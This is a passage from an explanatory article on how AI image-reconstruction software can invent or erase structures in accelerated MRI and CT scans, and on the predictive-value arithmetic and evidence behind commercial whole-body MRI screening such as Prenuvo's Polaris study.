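Here x is the body, written as a list of numbers, one for each cell of the image. A is the physics of the machine, which turns a body into signals, y is the recorded signals, and n is the noise in them. Reconstruction means working backwards from y to x. The equation simplifies ultrasound, because the path of the sound depends on the tissue it crosses, but Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, proved their main results for such machines too.

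Suppose an image has only four cells, two by two, and the machine records only the total of each row and each column. Three different bodies could produce the same signals:

| Body | Top row | Bottom row | Row totals | Column totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| Bright at top left and bottom right | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| Bright at top right and bottom left | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |

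The bodies differ by a pattern that adds 1 along one diagonal and subtracts 1 along the other. The pattern sums to zero in every row and column, so the machine cannot detect it. All such patterns form what is called the null space of A.

Real scanners have this problem whenever they record an incomplete set of signals, which is the usual way to make a scan faster. An MRI machine collects its signals in lines at a fixed rate, so skipping three lines in four makes the scan four times as fast, which engineers call fourfold acceleration. Noise makes the problem worse by hiding patterns that change the signals only slightly. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, use the term "generalized null space" for both these patterns and those that don't change the signals at all. The senior member of their group was Mark Anastasio, one of the specialists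 Hart consulted about Midjourney.

The patient's signals can't fill the null space, so the software has to fill it another way. Older programs apply a simple rule, such as assuming that images are mostly smooth areas with few edges. A neural network fills it from its training images. If most of those were bright at top right and bottom left, the network will return the third body in the table even when the patient is the second. Checking an image against the recorded signals catches many errors, but it can't catch this one because the image will match all four recorded totals exactly.

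No program can escape the problem entirely. If two bodies produce the same signals, a program that gives one answer must be wrong about at least one of them. The safest answer is halfway between the two, which here is the even image, off by 1 in every cell for both patients. Iagaru and colleagues describe how *The troublesome kernel* (2020) proved a trade-off: software that is too accurate on some images will, with high probability, hallucinate on others that produce nearly the same signals.

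### What counts as a hallucination

Bhadra and colleagues divide every image into a part that the signals determine and a part that lies in the null space. Their "hallucination map" is the software's null-space part minus the body's true one, counted only where the software's part isn't zero. For the patient who is bright at top left and bottom right, the true null-space part is +1 in those two cells and −1 in the others. The network that returned the opposite pattern has −1 and +1 instead, so the map is −2 where the patient is bright and +2 where the network drew brightness that doesn't exist.

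Calculating this map requires the body's true structure, which is unknown in a clinic. Researchers usually start with a complete scan instead, remove some of the data, and compare the image the software makes from the rest with the image from the complete scan.

Under this definition, software that returned the even image would score zero although both bright cells are missing, because it added nothing to the null space. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counts both false structures added and real ones removed. Kc's team works at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates scanners. The broader definition suits patients better, since a tumor missing from the image does the same harm whatever appears in its place.

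Unlike random noise, a hallucination can recur in every scan, because the same body, machine and software produce the same filled-in part. Bhadra and colleagues found that hallucinated areas tended to appear in similar places across patients, while errors in general were more scattered. A scanner could therefore do very well on the repeatability test described above and still show the same false structure at every visit.

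Ordinary artifacts come from things like metal implants and patient movement, or from an inaccurate model of the scanner. Bhadra and colleagues altered their test signals to imitate an inaccurate model, and the same false structure appeared with all three reconstruction methods they used. They did not count it as a hallucination, because the methods' assumptions had not caused it. Radiologists can also make mistakes when reading an image. A second radiologist may spot a tumor that the first overlooked, but can't find one that the software has removed from the image.

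### Provoked errors and spontaneous ones

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks for MRI and CT. They first searched for tiny input changes that would alter a network's output as much as possible. Barely visible changes produced false structures, some of them hard to dismiss as errors, while a conventional method given the same altered data was unaffected. The researchers also added small card symbols and letters to the images as stand-ins for details such as tumors. A CT network trained only on ellipses lost all of them. An MRI network called Deep MRI kept them clearly without having been trained on such symbols, but it was one of the networks that tiny changes badly affected. Three of the six networks produced worse images when given more data per scan than in training.

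Researchers disagree about how much these tiny changes matter in hospitals. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, argue that such precisely tailored noise is extremely unlikely in real life. Buğday et al. (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, provoked hallucinations in current networks with imperceptible changes and concluded that ordinary noise could easily do the same. Their experiment only weakly supports that conclusion because they also searched for harmful changes instead of drawing them at random, so errors that nobody tried to provoke are better evidence.

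The fastMRI challenges, public contests in reconstructing MRI scans from incomplete data, produced some examples of invented and erased structures. In 2019, each radiologist on the panel ranked 1,840 images by overall quality (*Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition*, 2020). For the next contest, the organizers asked about disease instead. Six radiologists compared the three best entries in each category with brain scans made from complete data, without knowing which team had made which image (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, 2020). The 18 cases included tumors and strokes.

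At fourfold acceleration, several radiologists saw little difference between the entries in how well they showed the disease. At eightfold, and on scanners whose manufacturers weren't in the training data, several said that none of the images would be acceptable. One fourfold image contained a blood vessel that didn't exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. An eightfold image showed a bright line resembling a fluid-filled cleft. In other cases the software made an abnormality look like normal anatomy, such as a vessel or a groove in the brain's surface, so a radiologist would have no reason to examine it further.

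Iagaru and colleagues studied how an abnormality can vanish this way. They simulated eightfold acceleration on brain images and pasted details from one patient's image into another's, keeping only the part of each detail that would barely change the signals. In four of their five examples, the result still looked realistic. One image had gained a cyst in the pineal gland, and others had gained or lost blood vessels. A standard network produced almost the same image with or without the change, so it would have erased the cyst and drawn the missing vessels back in. A mass did change the signals noticeably, so software whose images match the signals could not have invented it. Small details are likelier to survive in practice than these examples suggest, because the simulation used a single receiver coil, while hospital machines use several and collect more information. However, the team also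 proved that some loss or invention of small details is unavoidable under fairly mild conditions.

Kc and colleagues measured how often software invents or erases structures in CT images. Their method compares small patches of the software's image with the same patches of a complete scan and flags those where detail of medium fineness doesn't match. They trained a network on CT scans of six patients to restore images with a quarter of the normal resolution, then tested it on 188 images of another patient, divided into 12,032 patches. The method flagged 3.7% of the patches when the test images were as smooth as the training images, and 6.5% when they were sharper. The network had split one loop of bowel into two, added a spot resembling plaque, and turned some fat into air. Radiologists look for air in unexpected places because it can signal a serious problem.

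The same study suggests that the problem is not limited to AI. On MRI scans at threefold acceleration, the method flagged 22% of patches from a neural network and 21% from a conventional program that uses a hand-written rule. It flagged 31% from a simple reconstruction that did not fill in missing data, and 1% from the complete data. The network recovered some information but did not replace the missing signals. These rates come from four scans of children, reconstructed by a network trained on adults, so they are weak evidence about any commercial product.

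### Why a good score can hide a missing tumor

Engineers often score a reconstruction by its average agreement with a reference image. In a 512-by-512 image, a 10-by-10 lesion covers 100 of the 262,144 pixels, or about 0.04%, so erasing it hardly changes the average.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a common score for how closely an image matches a reference. It averages the squared error over all pixels and expresses the result in decibels, with higher numbers meaning better agreement. In a 262,144-pixel image, a lesion might cover 100 pixels and be brighter than its surroundings by 20% of the full brightness scale. If software erases the lesion but reproduces everything else perfectly, the average squared error is 0.04 × 100 ÷ 262,144, or about 0.000015, and the PSNR is 48 decibels. If another program keeps the lesion but leaves faint noise of 2% of full scale everywhere, the average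 squared error is 0.0004 and the PSNR is 34 decibels, 14 lower than for the image with no lesion.

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and has a maximum of 1, has a similar weakness. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, the finalists' average scores fell only from about 0.96 at fourfold acceleration to 0.95 at eightfold, where radiologists began to reject the images. One team lost roughly 0.3 because its software had made the air around the head black, where the reference images had noise. Muckley and colleagues also reported high scores for images with hallucinations. SSIM ranked the programs reasonably well, since the finalist with the highest score was also the radiologists' favorite in 16 of the 18 cases, but it did not reveal particular false vessels.

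When Kc and colleagues built a more advanced version of their CT network, its PSNR on familiar images improved from 36.7 to 39.9 decibels, but the share of flagged patches also rose, from 3.7% to 4.2%. Some of that increase may be false alarms. The researchers point out that standard phantom measurements of sharpness and noise date from a time of simpler software and don't show what a network will do to a patient's image. The water-tank tests that suit a conventional scanner are therefore necessary but not sufficient for one with learned reconstruction.

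### Why a realistic look is no evidence

A study published in the journal *Radiology* in March 2026 suggests that even experienced radiologists may not notice a false structure. In the study, 17 radiologists reviewed 264 X-rays, half real and half made by ChatGPT or by RoentGen, a program that generates chest X-rays. According to Particle.news' *Deepfake X-Rays Can Fool Radiologists and AI, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, only 41% of the radiologists suspected synthetic images before the researchers mentioned them. Once they knew, they sorted real from fake correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%.

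The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that years of experience did not help radiologists spot the fakes, though specialists in bones and muscles did better than others. The lead author, Mickael Tordjman, said the fakes often look too perfect. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports the result most relevant to scanners. The fake images showed patients who did not exist, but their signs of disease were convincing enough that the radiologists diagnosed them about as accurately as those in real images, at around 92%.

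Generating a whole X-ray from a written request is different from reconstructing a scan, where the measured signals constrain most of the picture. But the study shows that software can reproduce the features radiologists use to judge whether an image is real. If a network trained on MRI scans ever produced Midjourney's maps, their advertised resemblance to MRI would be even weaker evidence of accuracy.

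### What learned reconstruction has achieved

Hospitals already use this software widely, and the case for it is strong because shorter scans mean less discomfort, less blurring from movement and shorter waiting lists. Haller et al. describe a study of 7,346 examinations on 10 MRI machines in which one product cut scanning time by up to 53% and the time each patient occupied the room by up to 41%. Another product, built into the scanner, cut scanning time by up to 27% but made little difference to room time. *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans* reports that Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost shortened one brain sequence from 3 minutes 51 seconds to 2 minutes 37 seconds.

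Others have used the gain to get finer images. *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* describes a protocol that halved the width of the image cells from 0.4 to 0.2 millimeters while cutting the total time from 10 minutes 14 seconds to 9 minutes 30. Smaller cells don't necessarily show more real detail, because software can divide any image into smaller cells. Ezra, a company that sells whole-body MRI, has FDA clearance for Ezra Flash, which enhances images of the brain, abdomen and pelvis, according to Stempniak in *Imaging startup Ezra hopes to launch 15-minute, $500 whole-body MRI by 2026*.

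Haller et al. asked manufacturers for the published evidence on their certified products and received 93 studies covering about 12,000 patients. Of these studies, 94% had someone judge image quality by eye, 90% measured noise or contrast over large areas, and only 29% clearly examined whether small lesions remained visible. The manufacturers chose which studies to send, so the published evidence as a whole is unlikely to be better.

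The little direct evidence on small lesions is mixed. In a study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases, accelerated MRI had a sensitivity of 92% and was more likely to miss faint lesions under 4 millimeters. Haller et al. also reproduce scans of a patient whose probable tiny metastases were visible on a standard MRI, disappeared on a follow-up made with a commercial AI product, and reappeared on the next standard scan. They nonetheless judge that hallucinations are probably rare at the two- to fourfold acceleration of most products, and they note that readers can often recognize one by checking neighboring slices and other image types from the same examination.

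More recent evidence makes that judgment look somewhat optimistic. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of Deep Resolve Boost in which Hakim and colleagues found that 95.7% of accelerated brain sequences looked as good as the standard ones or better. Yet 84.8% contained a new artifact, often in the brainstem or the gray matter deep in the brain, and the outlines of the hippocampus were less clear. In two patients, the artifacts could have been mistaken for disease until doctors compared them with other images. Many of the new artifacts were probably harmless, and a shorter scan can cause some without AI, but an image can evidently look good overall and still contain new errors.

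Software can also change measurements. In one study of multiple sclerosis, accelerated MRI measured the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, as 4% larger than standard MRI did, and the whole brain as 0.9% smaller. Healthy people lose roughly 1% of their brain volume a year, so a change of software between two scans could look like a year of aging. Midjourney's plan to track muscle and fat over time carries the same risk.

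### Tests that would catch it

The most direct test is to scan the same people twice, once at full length and once at the shorter setting, and have readers compare the two. Muckley and colleagues simulated shorter scans by deleting data from complete ones, and recommended confirming the results with scans that really are shorter. Midjourney could do this by using its 20-minute scan as the reference for a 60-second one, with MRI as a check on both. The shorter scan would lose nothing if the company reached 60 seconds with faster electronics. But if it did so by recording a twentieth of the data, the software would have to fill in far more than it does in the MRI products that hospitals use. With slices 6 centimeters apart, almost anything drawn between them would come from the software's training.

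Scans of healthy volunteers contain few lesions, so researchers also need to add some. They simulate a lesion of known size and contrast and add its effect to the raw signals before the software runs, because pasting it into the finished image would not test the software. *LesionStudio* (2026) is a platform for doing this in emission tomography, which includes PET and other scans that map a radioactive tracer in the body. A physician found 26 of 30 synthetic lesions and could not tell them from the patients' real ones, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result comes from a single reader and has a margin of error from 0.34 to 0.64.

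Researchers can then score the software by what readers find instead of by average agreement. *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction Methods for Photoacoustic Computed Tomography* (2026) used a computer program as the reader. The program had to decide whether a lesion was present at a known location and, in a second task, which of four locations contained one. Training for such tasks can also improve the software. *Survey of Deep Learning and Physics-Based Approaches in Computational Wave Imaging* (2024) describes a network for breast ultrasound tomography that was trained to preserve the features a tumor-finding program uses. Its detection score was more than 20% higher than those of conventional software and a network without that training. Kc and colleagues point out that these tests cover only the lesions researchers thought to include, while hallucinations are unpredictable.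 Comparing every patch of the image with a complete scan is a broader check.

Every test should include people and machines unlike those in the training data. In the fastMRI challenge, many networks trained on Siemens scans failed on General Electric scans because the General Electric files lacked some extra samples that Siemens machines save. One finalist's images in that test averaged 3.08 for artifacts on a four-point scale, where 3 was bad enough to affect diagnosis. A spa scanner should be tested on heavier people, because a network trained on slim volunteers would have to guess more about them. It should also be tested on people with tumors, because healthy customers supply very few examples.

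Software can also produce a map of its own uncertainty. One approach uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image step by step. Running it several times on the same signals gives several possible images, and the map marks where they differ. Iagaru and colleagues warn that such maps can be falsely reassuring, because if every run shares the same wrong assumption, the images will agree on the same mistake. Li and Rosellon-Inclan (2025), in *CHEM*, instead calibrate the uncertainty on images whose true content is known. They tested this on astronomical and everyday photographs, not medical scans. Such calibration holds on average for images similar to the calibration set, so it offers the least protection to patients with rare tumors.

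Any of these tests needs many scans to show that errors are rare. If 100 scans contain no invented lesion, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 scans without an invented lesion.

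## Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value when one scan looks for many diseases

Even if the software never invented a structure, a whole-body scan would still raise false alarms, because healthy bodies contain real cysts, nodules and benign lumps that can look like cancer. Sensitivity measures how often a scan is right about sick people, and specificity measures how often it is right about healthy people. But a customer with a report already knows the result and wants to know whether they are sick.

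### From a result to a probability

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the scan flagged 116, and 18 of them had the cancer, so its positive predictive value was 18 ÷ 116, or about 16%, even though its sensitivity and specificity were both 90%. It cleared 884 people, and 882 of them did not have the cancer, so its negative predictive value was about 99.8%.

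The same sum works for any scan. If Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and P is prevalence, then:

Positive predictive value = (Se × P) ÷ (Se × P + (1 − Sp) × (1 − P))

Negative predictive value = (Sp × (1 − P)) ÷ (Sp × (1 − P) + (1 − Se) × P)

In the formula for positive predictive value, Se × P is the share of people tested who get a true alarm, and (1 − Sp) × (1 − P) is the share who get a false one. When a disease is rare, healthy people greatly outnumber sick ones, so even a small error rate among the healthy can produce more false alarms than true ones. The table shows the results for a scan with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in three groups of 10,000 people.

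| Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18 | 998 | 1.8% | 99.98% |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 16% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% | 97% |

Doctors often do this calculation with odds. A flag from this scan is nine times as likely in a sick person (90%) as in a healthy one (10%), so it multiplies the odds of disease by nine. At a prevalence of 2%, the odds are 1 to 49 before the scan and 9 to 49 after a flag, which is again a probability of about 16%.

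### Twelve organs on one report

A whole-body report combines separate judgments about organs such as the brain, thyroid, lungs, liver and kidneys, and any of these judgments can be wrong. Suppose a radiologist reads 12 organs, correctly clears each healthy one 98% of the time, and makes errors independently. A healthy person's chance of a completely clean report is then 0.98¹², or about 78%, so about 22% of healthy people would get at least one false alarm.

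Now suppose that 10,000 people have the scan, that 150 of them have cancer, and that the scan detects 80% of those cancers.

| | Has cancer | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 2,120 | 2,240 |
| Cleared | 30 | 7,730 | 7,760 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,240 people flagged, 120 have cancer, so the positive predictive value is about 5%. To cut false alarms to 5% of healthy people, the radiologist would have to correctly clear each healthy organ 99.6% of the time, and even then only about one flagged person in five would have cancer.

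The share of healthy people who get a false alarm depends on whether errors for different diseases are independent. If the errors all fell on the same people, perhaps because some bodies are lumpier than others, only 2% of healthy people would get a false alarm and the positive predictive value would be 38%. If nobody got more than one false alarm, 24% would get one. The real share lies somewhere between, and the surveys of healthy people described below mostly suggest that many people get flagged.

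The negative predictive value of 99.6% in the table is high mainly because few of the people scanned have cancer. Telling all 10,000 people that they do not have cancer would be right 98.5% of the time, and a scan with the same specificity that missed half of the cancers would still have a negative predictive value of 99.0%. It is fairer to judge a clear report by how much it lowers the risk of cancer. Here the risk falls from 1 in 67 to about 1 in 260, which is a real reduction but a much less dramatic one than "99.6%" suggests.

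### Counting people, organs, lesions and biopsies

Companies and researchers can calculate specificity and predictive values by organ or by person, and the results can differ greatly. The 10,000 people in the example have 120,000 organs between them. Counted by organ, specificity is 98% and negative predictive value is 99.97%. Counted by person, they are 78% and 99.6%. Both sets of figures are correct, but the count by person is the relevant one for customers because each receives a single report covering the whole body.

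Counting by person can also overstate a scan's sensitivity. Of the 30 people whose cancers the scan missed, about six would have a false alarm in some other organ. Counting them as detected would raise sensitivity from 80% to 84%. Something like this seems to have happened in a Taiwanese hospital's screening program. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying ONCO-RADS to whole-body MRI cancer screening in a retrospective cohort*, had two radiologists rate the scans of 2,064 people without symptoms on ONCO-RADS, a five-point scale from 1 (normal) to 5 (cancer highly likely). Each person received the highest score given to any region of their body. Two people with a score of 3 had cancer, but only one of the findings rated 3 was a cancer. These numbers fit only if the other person's cancer was in a region that the radiologists had rated as harmless.

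Counting by lesion gives the smallest percentages. In a Polish study described by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, radiologists recorded 3,375 findings in 659 people, 98% of those scanned. Nine lesions in seven people were malignant or possibly malignant, which is 0.3% of lesions but about 1% of people.

The biggest mistake is to confuse the share of abnormal reports that turn out to be cancer with the share of biopsies that do. Most people with an abnormal report never have a biopsy, because further tests settle the matter first. Kierans, Hentel and colleagues (2026), in *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program*, describe a 54-year-old at their New York hospital whose scan showed a 4.2-centimeter mass that might have been in the stomach. A second MRI, with an injected contrast agent, showed that it was a harmless tangle of blood vessels on the liver. This false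 alarm counts toward the first share but not the second, because the patient had no biopsy. A 38-year-old with a suspected stomach tumor counts toward both, having had a CT scan, an endoscopy and a biopsy, which found stray pancreatic tissue.

Suppose that further imaging clears 95% of the 2,120 false alarms in the example and none of the cancers. Doctors would then biopsy 226 people and find cancer in 120, or 53%. The scan's positive predictive value would be 5% when calculated from its reports and 53% when calculated from the biopsies. The 53% reflects the doctors' follow-up much more than the scan's accuracy.

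### What radiologists find in healthy people

Most studies of whole-body MRI in people without symptoms are observational. Researchers scan a group, or review old reports, and count the findings. CFPCLearn's *Whole-Body MRI for Cancer Screening*, an evidence summary for Canadian family doctors, draws on two systematic reviews of such studies. The older review covers 12 studies and 6,214 people, and the newer one, by Martins da Fonseca and colleagues, covers 10 studies and about 9,000 people. According to the summary, neither review can yield a sensitivity or specificity, because the researchers mostly did not find out how many people with negative scans had cancer.

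The best evidence on people who did not buy their own scans comes from Pomerania, in northeastern Germany, where researchers invited a sample of the general population to have one. In *The effects of incidental findings from whole-body MRI*, Richter, Sierocinski and colleagues (2020) followed 3,371 participants through the records of the regional university's pathology department. The researchers had notified 1,022 of them (30%) of a finding that called for medical attention, and 83% of those findings were suspected tumors.

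More recent numbers come from commercial and hospital programs. *Real-World Evidence from 80,000+ Whole-Body MRIs* (Datta, Chodakiewitz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes reports from 21 Prenuvo clinics. RSNA's *Whole-Body MRI Expands, Leaving Patients Weighing Risks* gives early results from Weill Cornell, the New York hospital where Kierans works.

| Study | People | Had some finding | Needed follow-up | Cancer |
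|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older review, in CFPCLearn | 6,214 | 94% | 30% | 1.1% confirmed |
| Newer review, in CFPCLearn | About 9,000 | No pooled figure | 12% | 1.6% confirmed |
| Richter and colleagues | 3,371 | No figure | 30% | 1.1% confirmed after notification |
| Hu and colleagues | 2,064 | 100% scored 2 or more | 3.9% scored 3 or more | 1.2% confirmed |
| Datta and colleagues | 81,786 | 61%, of some clinical relevance | About 5% | 2.2% suspected |
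| Weill Cornell, in RSNA | About 160 | 90% | About 30% | About 1% of findings, confirmed or suspected |

The share of people with confirmed cancer is fairly stable across these studies, at 1.1 to 1.6%, and the newer review's 95% interval is 1.2 to 2.0%. But the share needing follow-up varies about eightfold. The groups differ in age and the scans differ in quality, but much of the gap must come from what each team decided was worth following up. The newer review also found a wide spread in biopsies, from 2 to 22% of people across studies.

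The 94% figure also deserves less weight than it usually gets. It comes from studies of 1,165 people, under a fifth of those in the review, and it counts findings such as worn discs and simple cysts. SimonMed, another company that sells whole-body MRI, reported abnormalities in more than 90% of over 2,700 patients. A company announcement in Imaging Technology News, *SimonMed Imaging to Present Latest Technology Updates at RSNA 2025* (2025), presents this as a sign of the scan's potential for preventive medicine, but a scan with no preventive value could find abnormalities just as often.

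Richter and colleagues checked what happened to the 1,022 people they had notified. Within two years, 38 of them (3.7%, close to the 5% in the worked example) had a biopsy that showed a malignancy, compared with 16 in the two years before the scan. The number with a biopsy that found no tumor rose from 80 to 128. After adjusting for age, sex, cancer history and other differences, the researchers found that notification of an MRI finding roughly doubled the rate of biopsies.

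These figures are rough because some participants already knew they had cancer and the pathology department did not receive every biopsy in the region, especially from people who lived far away. The team also did not link individual biopsies to specific findings. The team still advised researchers to notify participants of fewer findings, and the counts support this advice.

Scans find serious disease in more people when other conditions are counted as well as cancer. *The impact of reporting magnetic resonance imaging incidental findings* reports that radiologists found something potentially serious in about 18% of participants in UK Biobank, a large British research project. *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a German study, cites a UK Biobank result that only about a fifth of such findings led to a serious final diagnosis. Together these suggest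 that roughly 3 or 4 people in 100 had a serious condition, and about 14 in 100 had a potentially serious finding that did not lead to a serious diagnosis.

### Polaris

Prenuvo's main evidence on accuracy is a study it calls Polaris. The study, *Noncontrast screening whole body MRI with diffusion-weighted imaging for multi cancer detection* (Westgate, Nayeri and colleagues, 2025), looked back at 1,011 people whom a single clinic had scanned in 2022. Researchers phoned the patients to ask about biopsies and diagnoses, with a median follow-up of 14 months. Fifty people had tissue sampled because of the scan. The researchers excluded nine whose procedures had a purpose beyond diagnosis. Of the remaining 41 biopsies, 51% found cancer. In all, the scans led to 22 cancer diagnoses, or 2.2% of the group. Two more people had breast cancers that the scan had missed.

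Prenuvo announced the results as coming from people "with no specific symptoms", but 18% of the patients had come because of specific symptoms. Leaving them out would not lower the detection rate, because 19 of the 22 cancers were in the other patients.

Polaris's counts give an estimated sensitivity of 92%, since the scan detected 22 of 24 known cancers. With so few cancers, the 95% interval is wide, from about 74% to 98%. The estimate is probably too high, because a cancer that nobody had diagnosed by the time of the phone call was counted as no cancer.

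Specificity is another matter. Calculating it requires the number of people whose reports called for further tests, and the abstract does not give it. At least 50 people must have had such reports, because 50 had tissue sampled. Beyond that, the answer depends entirely on the missing number:

| If the scan flagged | Positive predictive value | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people (5%) | 44% | 97% |
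| 100 people (10%) | 22% | 92% |
| 300 people (30%) | 7% | 72% |

The first row matches the 5% in Prenuvo's later data, and the last matches the German cohort. Scans that performed like these two rows would be very different products. It is odd that Prenuvo has not settled the question by publishing one count from records it already has.

Prenuvo's best-known figure is a negative predictive value (NPV) of 99.8%. Its press release applies this to patients "with a clear scan". However, *Clarifying interpretation of cancer detection utility from whole-body MRI* (Chodakiewitz, Durand and Exuzides, 2025), a letter from the company to a radiology journal, applies it to everybody who did not have a biopsy and describes it as "a proxy metric rather than a formal diagnostic NPV". That group includes any patients whose scans were not clear but whose doctors chose to watch the finding.

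The definition of a negative scan hardly changes the negative predictive value. Counting everyone except the 50 people who had biopsies as negative gives 959 ÷ 961, or 99.8%. If the scan had flagged 300 people and the two missed cancers were among the other 711, the value would be 99.7%. A low value would be hard to get, because telling all 1,011 people that they were free of cancer would have been right 97.6% of the time. Still, the cancer risk among people without biopsies was about a tenth of the group's average, which is a respectable result if the follow-up caught most of the missed cancers.

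Prenuvo's *From reactive "sick-care" to proactive health care* compares its rate of positive biopsies, 50%, with about 25% for mammography in women aged 40 to 49. The comparison is fair for biopsies, but it leaves out false alarms that are ruled out before a biopsy. The 50% would also fall to 44% if all 50 tissue samples were counted.

Chodakiewitz and colleagues point out that whole-body MRI finds cancer in 1.6 to 2.2% of people, compared with 0.4 to 0.5% of mammograms and roughly 1% of lung CT scans in heavy smokers. A scan that looks for every cancer should find more than a scan that looks for one. Most mammograms are also repeat scans, done after earlier ones found the cancers that had built up over years, whereas a first whole-body scan finds that backlog. Detection rates also include cancers that would never have caused harm.

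Mammography does help Prenuvo's case in another way. American radiologists call back about one woman in ten for further tests, and about 5% of those women have cancer. Doctors therefore already accept a positive predictive value as low as the one in the 12-organ example, if the follow-up is mild and the benefit is proven.

### The dispute over base rates

In May 2026 Matthew Davenport, a radiologist at the University of Michigan, and Scott Reeder published "Elective MRI Screening of the General Public—Buyer Beware" in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists speak out against whole-body MRI screening in prominent editorial*, they argued that screening works only when people are likely enough to have important disease before the scan. "If the pretest odds are too low, more people will be hurt than helped", they wrote. Whole-body MRI finds cancer in one or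 two people in 100. Harmless, slow-growing and dangerous growths often look the same on the scan, so it often leads to uncertainty and more tests. Davenport told MedCity News' *Researchers Say Whole-Body MRI Companies Are Inflating the Scans’ Medical Benefits* (2026) that 20 to 40% of scans find something that leads to further investigation or lifelong monitoring.

In June, Patel, Brook and Durand (2026) replied for Prenuvo in *Evaluating Whole-Body MRI Screening on Its Own Merits*, objecting that the editorial treats the scan as a cancer test with a single low base rate. The scan also looks for fatty liver, aneurysms, fibroids and many other conditions, some of them very common in middle age. They cite the Pomeranian cohort, where 36% of people had a potentially relevant finding but fewer than 6% of findings were malignant. They attribute the high follow-up rate to the number of organs scanned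 rather than to excess false positives.

Both sides have financial interests. Three Prenuvo employees who hold equity or stock options wrote the company's letter, while Davenport disclosed stock options and consulting fees from Covera Health, another healthcare company, according to University of Michigan Health's *Doctors urge caution regarding elective MRI scans*. Readers can check the arguments without deciding whose interest is worse.

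Davenport and Reeder are right about the arithmetic, and the German biopsies support it. But a low predictive value alone does not show that scans hurt more people than they help, because it does not measure how much harm each false alarm does. In Polaris, about 20 of 1,011 people had a diagnostic biopsy that found no cancer, roughly one for every cancer found. If those biopsies were the main harm, the trade-off would look reasonable. But the study could not count the extra scans and appointments, a limitation noted in the paper.

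Prenuvo is right that one base rate does not fit every condition. Suppose that a quarter of customers have fatty liver, and that MRI detects it with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In 10,000 people, the scan would give 2,250 true positives and 375 false positives, a positive predictive value of 86%. A correct finding of fatty liver is not a false positive just because the patient does not have cancer.

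Combining the fatty livers with the cancer alarms from the 12-organ example gives 2,370 true alarms out of 4,865, which raises the average predictive value from 5% to 49%. But the chance that a shadow on a person's kidney is cancer has not changed. Prenuvo's statement that pretest probability applies "less so to multi-condition tools" is therefore wrong. Pretest probability applies to each condition separately, and pooling the results does not give a single predictive value that is meaningful to a patient.

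The German cohort also gives Prenuvo less support than its letter implies. *Potentially relevant incidental findings on research whole-body MRI* (2012) reports 1,052 findings that the researchers disclosed to participants. Radiologists judged 62 of them malignant and 383 benign, and the other 607 (58%) were of unclear nature. The 94% of findings not judged malignant therefore can't all be counted as useful diagnoses, because most of them were still unexplained.

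### What counts as actionable

Daniel Durand, Prenuvo's chief medical officer, told MedCity News that critics use "false positive" so broadly that it includes precancerous lesions and growing benign masses, which surgeons regularly operate on. He has a point, because whether a finding is a false positive depends on the stated target. In a study that counts only cancer, a dangerous aneurysm would be a false positive.

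Counting every abnormality as a success is also a mistake. Prenuvo grades findings on its own five-point scale of clinical significance. Datta and colleagues found that 61% of customers scored 3 or higher, meaning some degree of potential relevance. The most common sites were the spine (22% of people), the liver (16%) and the thyroid (10%). Almost half of the spine findings were wear in the neck, nearly all of the liver findings were fat, and nearly all of the thyroid findings were nodules. Kierans and colleagues list spinal wear as present in 50 to 60% of people in their forties and recommend no further imaging for those without symptoms. A finding can therefore be correct and score as clinically relevant on Prenuvo's scale, yet need no action at a hospital.

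Fatty liver is a stronger example for Prenuvo because losing weight can reverse it. Whether that benefit can be attributed to the scan depends on whether the doctor already suspected fatty liver and whether the patient loses weight because of the scan.

Researchers could settle much of this argument by listing the target conditions before the study starts, stating the stage or size at which each would change a patient's care, and reporting a predictive value for each. The list would include aneurysms above a certain width but not worn discs. Now each side can decide what counts after seeing the findings.

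### Would a higher threshold solve the problem?

The companies' most practical answer to critics is to flag fewer findings. Daniel Sodickson, chief medical scientist at Function Health, which owns Ezra, told MedCity News that his company rejects "scan everything and flag everything" and concentrates on the most dangerous cancers in selected organs. Sean Raj of SimonMed says AI and specialist readers reduce false positives, although neither company gave a figure.

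Looking at fewer organs helps only a little. Suppose that the radiologist in the 12-organ example reads just five organs, and that these contain 100 of the 150 cancers. False alarms fall from 2,120 to about 950, but true ones fall from 120 to 80, so the positive predictive value rises only from 5% to 8%. Reading more strictly can do much better, as the Taiwanese results show:

| People flagged if they score | Number flagged | Had cancer | Positive predictive value | Known cancers not flagged |
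|---|---|---|---|---|
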